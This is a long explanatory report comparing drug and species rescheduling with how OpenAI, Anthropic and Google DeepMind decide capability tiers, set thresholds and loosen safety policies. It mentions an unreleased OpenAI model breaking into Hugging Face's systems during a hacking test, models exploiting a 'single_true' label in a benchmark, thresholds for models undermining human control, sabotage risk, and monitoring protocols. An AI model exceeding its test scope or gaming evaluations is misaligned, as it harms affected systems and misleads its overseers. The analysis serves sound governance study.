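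For hydrocodone, splitting the work between two agencies caused the most delay. HHS spent about eight of the fifteen years considering whether to reschedule the drug, and for the first four of those it was heading towards the opposite answer from DEA's. They disagreed about the drug itself, so a single agency might have had the same argument internally. The five years before DEA consulted HHS are harder to defend.

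Litigation played no part in the hydrocodone case, but it lengthened the first marijuana petition, which took almost twenty years. It has also kept Yellowstone's grizzlies on the threatened list since the first attempt to remove them in 2007. The courts found real faults in the agency's reasoning about the grizzlies, so the extra years weren't entirely wasted.

### Do deadlines and lawsuits help?

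Decisions on listing species have had deadlines since 1982, but the long waits show that a deadline alone doesn't make an agency faster. A missed deadline does give petitioners a strong case in court. *Environmental Litigation*, by the Government Accountability Office, reports that deadline suits between 2005 and 2015 involved 1,441 species. Most ended in settlements that set a timetable, because nobody disputed that the agency had missed its deadline.

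A timetable doesn't give FWS more biologists, so speeding up some decisions delays others. Suppose FWS can decide on 32 species a year, 320 are waiting, and another 32 join the queue each year. The average wait is then ten years. If a settlement moves 30 species to the front, they get a decision within a year, but each species they overtake waits almost a year longer. The average wait stays the same.

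A lawsuit shortens the average wait only if it gets the agency to decide more cases. This is possible, since the effect of policy periods suggests that budget alone doesn't determine the number of listings. The Center for Biological Diversity, where Puckett's co-author Noah Greenwald works, announced the study's results under a heading that included "Lawsuits Hasten Process for Protections" (*Study*, 2016). The study's data on lawsuits mainly support the narrower claim that lawsuits make the queue fairer. When someone sued to obtain a proposed rule, the species had already waited 4.19 years longer than species without a lawsuit, so litigants were choosing the most delayed cases. Moving those cases forward doesn't necessarily shorten the average wait.

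The 2015 drug law had a better chance of shortening waits because it reduced what DEA had to do before a rule took effect. Temporary scheduling requires even less, so DEA can complete it thirty days after giving notice. Both reduce scrutiny before the move, which is easier to accept for a new medicine, where FDA has just reviewed years of trials, than for a species or an old drug with a disputed record.

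### The two costs

Slow upgrades and slow downgrades cause different harms, in different places. A new medicine waiting for its first schedule belongs in the right-hand column below, even though it has no tier yet.

| | Rules too loose | Rules too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | addiction and overdoses | untreated patients, extra cost and travel, research that nobody starts |
| Species | further decline or extinction | needless limits on land use, money diverted from species in more danger |
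| Where the harm appears | hospital records, death certificates, wildlife surveys | company accounts and patients' complaints, but few public statistics |

People harmed by loose rules can often be identified. When someone dies of an overdose, the family knows the cause and a coroner records the drug. A patient whose pain would have responded to a drug still awaiting approval or rescheduling probably never finds that out, and the doctor records only that the pain continued. To measure the harm from delay, researchers have to estimate how the patient would have fared with the drug.

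Officials therefore have more to fear from wrongly loosening controls than from waiting too long. If people die after controls are loosened, reporters can trace the deaths to the decision, but hardly anyone can name a person harmed by another two years of waiting. Companies are an exception because they can calculate their lost sales, and Eisai had both the money and the motive to go to court. Patients who need a drug that can't be patented, or that no company has developed, have no company to bring such a case.

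Strict rules can also keep researchers from learning how much harm the rules do. Schedule I status hampers the trials that could show what benefits patients are missing. Congress tried to ease this problem for cannabis with a law on medical research. Cannabis Business Times' *Lawmakers 'Deeply Concerned' About Medical Cannabis Act's Implementation* reports that two congressmen later wrote to DEA and HHS about the remaining barriers and a report the agencies had not delivered by the law's deadline.

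## How do AI developers decide that a model has reached a higher tier?

The DEA took fifteen years to move hydrocodone pills up one schedule. In 2026, OpenAI publicly warned that a new model might belong in its highest tier for cybersecurity, and decided 25 days later that it did. OpenAI had defined that tier and run most of the tests itself, and its framework didn't require anyone else to agree. This arrangement also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a rating is right.

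### From a feared harm to a rating

Developers begin with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a particular disaster. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, and it must be something people could not have caused with the tools available in 2021.

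The developer then describes the ability that would make the disaster feasible. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), each "critical capability level" is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in one of the main ways the company foresees.

Developers can't test some of these thresholds directly, because no laboratory will let a novice try to build a biological weapon with an AI model's help, so they measure something related. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used, introduce mistakes and describe how the experiment failed. The model has to work out what went wrong. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI chose their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 per cent, as a sign that a model may have reached the High tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that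 Astra, its newest model at the time, scored 48 per cent.

Choosing such a score is harder when there is no human performance to compare with. OpenAI tested for Critical ability in biology by having models predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. It set the bar at 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and concedes that this was difficult. Astra scored 0.40. Tests can also fail for simpler reasons. OpenAI retired another protein test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label containing "single_true" that each question had exactly one right answer.

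A model may score low only because the testers did not bring out its full abilities. Developers therefore test versions that rarely refuse requests, and give them tools that an attacker could obtain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) told testers to assume that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the model. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model.

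OpenAI's staff compile a model's test scores in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which judges the evidence as a whole rather than relying on scores alone. The group may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as trials run by experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group reviews a second report on whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough.

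### Who makes the decision?

OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a person they designate, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate framework on complying with new laws, but it kept the framework described here as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

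Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects some of the directors. Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy. A version from April 2026 lets the trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

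Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". The governance section of its framework is one short paragraph that names no committee or officer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, calls that section thin and criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with limited outside accountability.

American drug law splits these jobs between HHS and DEA, and neither agency sells the drug. OpenAI's advisory group has a role somewhat like HHS's. However, HHS can block DEA from controlling a drug, while OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the group in either direction. A factory that wants its waste off EPA's hazardous list also pays for its own tests, but EPA judges the results.

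Splitting the work between two agencies may matter less than it seems. In the cases that government auditors counted, DEA's final decisions always matched HHS's advice, and the dispute over hydrocodone mainly caused delay. AI developers also have some reason to rate a model highly, since people who fix software flaws value a model that can find them. But a lower rating lets a company release its model sooner and with fewer restrictions, and the company holds most of the evidence. Drug companies have a similar interest in a looser schedule, but the law doesn't let them choose the schedule.

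### Three findings that can raise a tier

The clearest reason to raise a model's tier is evidence that it has crossed the threshold. A developer may also raise the tier because it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, or because the model has reached a warning level set below the threshold to gain time.

Suppose a single test could measure the ability, the threshold was 80 points, and any score could be wrong by up to 10 points. A score of 95 would show that the model had crossed the threshold. A score of 75 would mean a true value between 65 and 85, so the developer couldn't rule out a crossing. If the developer had also set a warning level at 60, it would start preparing at a score of 62, although the model's true value could be no higher than 72. Real thresholds are described in words, and developers have to use judgement to decide how large the error could be.

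When a developer acts because it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, inconclusive evidence moves the model to a higher tier. At a DEA hearing, by contrast, evenly balanced evidence leaves a drug where it is. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that it could be in this position for a long time, unable to make that case for models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

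Google DeepMind has the most explicit system of warning levels. It sets an "alert threshold" for each critical level to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying the safeguards for that level. The alert doesn't automatically raise the model's tier. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it is sensible when the threshold was too low, but a company in a hurry could also do so to avoid another alert.

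In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", lower tiers that cover significant but not severe harms and have their own, lighter safeguards. A model can be in one without being near a critical level. One of these tiers concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", so unresolved doubt is enough to place a model in the tier.

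### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic organised its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 it released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting them from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards were meant to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states. Anthropic required them for any model with "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

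Anthropic had found its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below this threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards. But that model had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed those safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. The company wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to have to improve them after the first attempt.

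Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, but wrote that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It determined that the model didn't need the stricter ASL-4. Anthropic released a companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 because that model had improved less.

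The new safeguards used separate AI systems to check what users typed and what Opus 4 wrote, and to block a small range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic was concerned with long exchanges that could guide someone through a whole weapons project, so it did not set out to block single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are very large, this would give staff more time to notice if someone were copying them.

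In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic committed to keep testing Opus 4 and reserved the right to remove or adjust the safeguards if it found that the model had not crossed the threshold. It set no deadline for deciding and didn't specify what result would be decisive. The DEA's temporary orders, by contrast, expire unless the agency completes the full procedure in time. Anthropic's policy required it to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but that review covered whether the safeguards were adequate, not whether a particular model needed them.

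### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, with no human involved, working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. When OpenAI adopted this wording in April 2025, it had no model at that level and had not yet specified the safeguards such a model would need.

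OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert opinion. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was in the High tier.

OpenAI introduced stricter security requirements for work on Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, and paused only the activities that didn't yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release.

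The effects of this finding are hard to separate from those of a security incident around the same time. During a test of its hacking ability, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns, and noted that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause to the incident, so the threshold finding does not explain all of the delay.

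One measure did follow directly from the finding. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began to monitor all use of Astra with software tools after 7 August, having previously required this only in certain training and tests. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. If the monitoring system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

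OpenAI also held back a large training run until 28 August. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds for Critical, its top tier.

#### The evidence for the designation

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. It had retired the tests it used for High because recent models solved nearly everything in them. Astra scored 100 per cent on one of the replacements, ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control.

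OpenAI suspected that this score was too high, because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered two previously unknown flaws. Other tests showed similar gains, including some that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI.

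| Test | Who ran it | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking through software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, solved at least once | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

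Astra could improve on the previous model without meeting the definition of Critical. The most direct evidence of whether it met that definition came from trials on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the trials for safety but were not allowed to give Astra any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that the experts later realised lacked some of its normal defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

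Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven "Elite" challenges. Testing conditions may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's trials. Irregular kept the model off the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents. Irregular may also have defined "hardened" more strictly.

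The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described two such successes in detail. Someone reading the threshold strictly could have kept Astra at High. OpenAI's decision is still reasonable, because a model that can break into two hardened products without guidance can probably break into others.

#### Release

OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement as the designation, and released Astra two days later. The company's leadership had made the decision after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cybersecurity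 functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give approved defenders wider access later.

### Why it gets harder to rule out a threshold

A developer can easily rule out that a model has reached a threshold if the model still fails at something much simpler. For example, one AI research threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic ruled this out for any model that couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model can do those tasks, testers have to assess the whole job, including parts that no short test covers well, such as choosing what to investigate.

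In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore didn't rely on them alone and also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable.

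For a model past the threshold, the policy required a document with a similar purpose, explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic was already doing part of what the policy required above the threshold, so wrongly placing the model below it was less dangerous. Its statement still fits awkwardly with its rule that it must treat a model as over the threshold whenever it can't rule that out. The effect of that rule depends heavily on how confident the company has to be, and the policy gave no figure. Anthropic replaced this threshold two weeks later.

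OpenAI has had similar trouble measuring AI research ability. It dropped one older test because models were solving nearly all of it, and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. In one newer test, models must find and fix 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to resolve. Astra scored 78 per cent in September 2026, below the company's bar for High. A model meets the High threshold if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which a debugging score can help assess but can't establish on its own.

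Google DeepMind can also judge a model's ability to do AI research by looking at whether the company's own work is speeding up, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. This avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it detects the ability only after it has begun to have an effect.

### The case for provisional upgrades

Opus 4 in 2025 and Astra in August 2026 both received stronger safeguards before their developers knew whether the models needed them. Anthropic gives several reasons for such provisional upgrades. Tests take longer as a model approaches a threshold, so a developer that waits for a firm answer has to hold the model back or release it under safeguards that may be too weak. With stronger safeguards, it can release the model and finish the assessment afterwards. It also learns how well those safeguards work before anyone's safety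 depends on them. And since it can release the model whatever the answer, it has less reason to argue that the model is harmless.

Stricter safeguards can also inconvenience users. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, and OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

A more serious complaint about provisional upgrades is that they can leave undecided whether the model has actually reached the higher tier. Once the safeguards are running and the model is on sale, the developer has little to gain from finishing the assessment. But other people still need to know whether Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, especially if another company is about to let anyone download a similar model without lasting safeguards. Reversing an unresolved upgrade is also hard to justify, because there is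 no original finding to compare new evidence with.

OpenAI did settle its question about Astra, and it had a reason to hurry because work was paused. Anthropic had less reason to hurry, since it had already released Opus 4 and expected the new filters to raise computing costs only moderately. The difference between the two dangers probably mattered more. Testers can have a model attack a real browser in a laboratory and see whether it gets in, but they can't run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon. Doubt about the biological weapons threshold could therefore last for as long as the model is in use.

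## How have AI developers lowered a tier or loosened its rules?

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025, it reserved the right to remove them if the model turned out not to need them. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as the latest version on 2 December, has no rule on who may propose moving a model down, what evidence they need or how long the decision may take. Neither its changelog nor Anthropic's public page of revisions records a model moving down, though both mainly track changes to the policy, so such a move might not appear in them.

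In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to reassess safeguards "if new evidence emerges". That could include evidence that a model is less dangerous than OpenAI thought, but the announcement describes no steps for a downgrade.

Developers also have fewer occasions to downgrade a model than IUCN has to downgrade a species. A population can recover, but a finished model doesn't lose its abilities, so a developer would have to rely on new knowledge, new criteria or changed surroundings. New knowledge that would justify a lower tier is hard to get. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful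 models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could hardly justify a downgrade on that evidence, even if it had a procedure for one.

Changing the rules is easier. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. The DEA, by contrast, normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before it loosens a control. Anthropic makes its revisions easy to trace. It posts marked-up copies of most versions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the thresholds that changed since the previous report.

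### Second thoughts about a danger

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching it triggered the stricter safeguards of a higher tier, ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more tests and faster preparation but doesn't raise the tier. Anthropic explains in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed these abilities, at the level first considered, did not call for ASL-3.

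Anthropic in effect downgraded an ability. IUCN would treat a similar correction to a species' status as new information and recheck the species against every criterion. Anthropic reported its new belief in the changelog without the evidence for it, so outsiders can't check the correction in the same way.

The October 2024 revision also relaxed some rules that Anthropic had failed to follow. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The first policy had called for a sixfold "buffer" between the models tested and the point of danger. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, and it dropped the figure because nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now had to make the case that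 a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance, and it added a threshold for AI research.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made a narrower change, reducing the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a foreign government or under pressure from one. The revised standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic first activated the standard later that month.

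Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not justify protection against employees who might steal a model. Its biological threat model involves many users gaining access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. For automated research, it saw the danger as AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which had little to do with stolen weights.

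The argument about employees is reasonable about probability, but it doesn't account for how bad a theft would be. A company can fix a jailbreak, but it can't recall stolen weights once a thief has posted them online. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic had already revised the list of attackers covered by ASL-3 in October 2024, and its argument didn't depend on anything learned since. If the company had kept the wider standard, it would have had to meet it within weeks or admit a gap.

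### OpenAI's new categories

In April 2025 OpenAI limited its framework to risks that met five conditions: they had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It also removed persuasion from the framework, planning to address mass manipulation through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which condition persuasion had failed. It also made nuclear and radiological dangers a research category, which has no thresholds of its own.

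In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended it because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack. That is a good reason not to delay a model over a persuasion score, but the difficulty of measuring the danger doesn't make it smaller.

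Persuasion has since returned in another document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four categories of risk. The other three each have three numbered tiers, but manipulation has none, so there is no threshold for a model to cross. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and prefers to rely on monitoring after release.

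OpenAI also abolished its two lower levels, Low and Medium. It had previously committed not to release any model above Medium, but now it could release a High model with adequate safeguards. This loosened the rules less than it might seem, because the old framework scored models with their safeguards switched on. A model that could help a novice make a weapon but usually refused might have scored High without its safeguards and Medium with them, so OpenAI could have released it under either framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed comparison of the two texts, calls the old method confused, since a model that refuses a plain request may still comply when someone tries harder. But it also finds little commitment in the new requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because the wording is so vague.

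The argument for dropping the lower levels is that they had no practical effect, since every model was at least Low and OpenAI was free to release Medium ones. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, counters that they helped people think about how models differed, on a scale from no danger to Critical. They would also have been useful for downgrades. A species leaving CITES Appendix I has to spend time in Appendix II, where members can monitor how trade affects it, but a model that dropped below High would now leave OpenAI's tiers altogether. In 2026, Google DeepMind instead added tiers below its critical levels.

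OpenAI also dropped two other promises from its old framework: to test versions of a model that it had specially trained for a particular misuse, and to have independent outsiders audit the results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping the testing requirement, though he was glad that it had updated the framework. According to the comparison, OpenAI had not kept either promise in practice, and the new wording on audits was "weaker but more honest". The same could be said of Anthropic's testing interval. Changing a rule to match practice makes the rule more accurate, but it also lets a company remove a requirement by ignoring it for long enough.

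### When a rival is less careful

If anyone can download a rival's model that explains how to make a weapon, removing the same answer from OpenAI's model prevents little harm. OpenAI therefore added a clause in 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

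Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as an admission that competition governs the company's decisions. The comparison of the two frameworks judged it more favourably, because a company that has to announce an adjustment and show that it is still the safer one is easier to hold to account than one that loosens its rules silently. However, the fourth condition only prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company and sets no minimum standard for the industry. If safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. If another developer then released a comparable system at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. Only the judgement about overall risk would prevent further reductions, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

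Anthropic had a similar clause from the start, and Williams and Freund describe how it broadened. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was on track to pass one imminently, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act.

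#### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. In February 2026, Version 3.0 dropped this language. It separated what Anthropic would do alone, chiefly maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections, from what it recommended to the whole industry. Protecting model weights against hostile governments became one of the industry recommendations.

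Anthropic gave several reasons. Thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so crossing one did not persuade others to act. Government action on AI safety had been slow. Some safeguards also required more than one company could do alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher tiers to make compliance easy, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", and now prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

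The main argument was that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept this. In their view, a company that cannot meet its own standard must either pause and fall behind, use its escape clause and be tempted to play down the added risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, though they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They also note that Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published the same day as the new policy, concedes that it was "easy to get the impression" of a binding promise, but points out that the company could always revise it.

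Anthropic's text weakens the argument from competition in one respect. The company writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore loosened its commitments based on a forecast, whereas the old clause had required a particular rival to be at or near a threshold before any loosening.

The revision also moved the burden of proof. Under the old clause, Anthropic had to keep its strict rules unless it could point to a careless rival. Under version 3.4, it must delay a highly capable model only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, in which case the policy does not require a delay.

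Anthropic now publishes goals in place of the old commitments and grades itself on them. It tries not to make a goal easier merely because it has failed to reach it. One goal was to build an internal system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The system had to match all the participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that softer goals can still produce work, although Anthropic both set the target and judged the result.

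### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has since split it in two, merged it again and reworded it twice. Version 3.0 set the bar at two years of AI progress compressed into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the speed at which AI systems as a whole improve. In April 2026 Anthropic published version 3.1, which specified overall speed, as the company had always intended. This is harder to meet, because doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

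Version 3.4, in July, dealt with a subtler case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the usual speed of progress but AI tools doubled it again. Overall progress would look steady, although half of it came from AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The weakness of this reading is that if chips became plentiful again, progress would jump to double its usual speed without warning.

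A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic says it may be sensible to have earlier, more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. Less than five months before, it had removed an earlier threshold for the work of an entry-level researcher.

Version 3.4 also loosened an internal check. Anthropic had promised to show its complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but the new version requires it to show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said that it needed to restrict its most sensitive information as the company grew. Other staff still receive a copy with minimal deletions.

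### Do the criteria move as models approach them?

When OpenAI changed its categories in 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of "moving the goalposts". She thought it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. METR, which assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, has since provided evidence on how close some models were. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

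| Anthropic's revision | What became looser | How close the models were |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | self-replication no longer raises the tier | no ASL-2 model had reached a harmful threshold, according to Anthropic |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | Opus 4 came under ASL-3 the same month |
| February 2026 | the entry-level researcher threshold disappears | Anthropic had called it increasingly hard to rule out two weeks earlier |
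| July 2026 | steady progress doesn't count, however much AI contributes | METR finds it plausible that models had crossed a week later |

Three of the four dates fit Bogen's worry, but they also fit Anthropic's explanation, because people have little reason to argue over a threshold's exact meaning until a model is near it. The direction of the changes is more informative. If Anthropic had only been clearing up ambiguities in the research threshold, some of its clarifications should have made the threshold easier to cross. The main changes in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 all made it harder to cross or confirmed an interpretation that did.

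OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 counts against the critics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company no longer thought its framework fitted the systems it was building. Axios reported that its models were at or near the Critical thresholds, so OpenAI might have been tempted to move those thresholds. Two weeks later, it applied the existing definition and classified Astra as Critical, although it could have rewritten the threshold first and left Astra at High.

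The changes OpenAI made in the meantime, such as wider monitoring, were stricter. It had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI gave no date for the new framework. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release, but a successor to the 2025 framework doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. Until it does, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the thresholds will change.

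Anthropic eventually declared that it had crossed its research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. If Anthropic had been determined to keep moving the threshold, it could have waited for firmer evidence before making the declaration.

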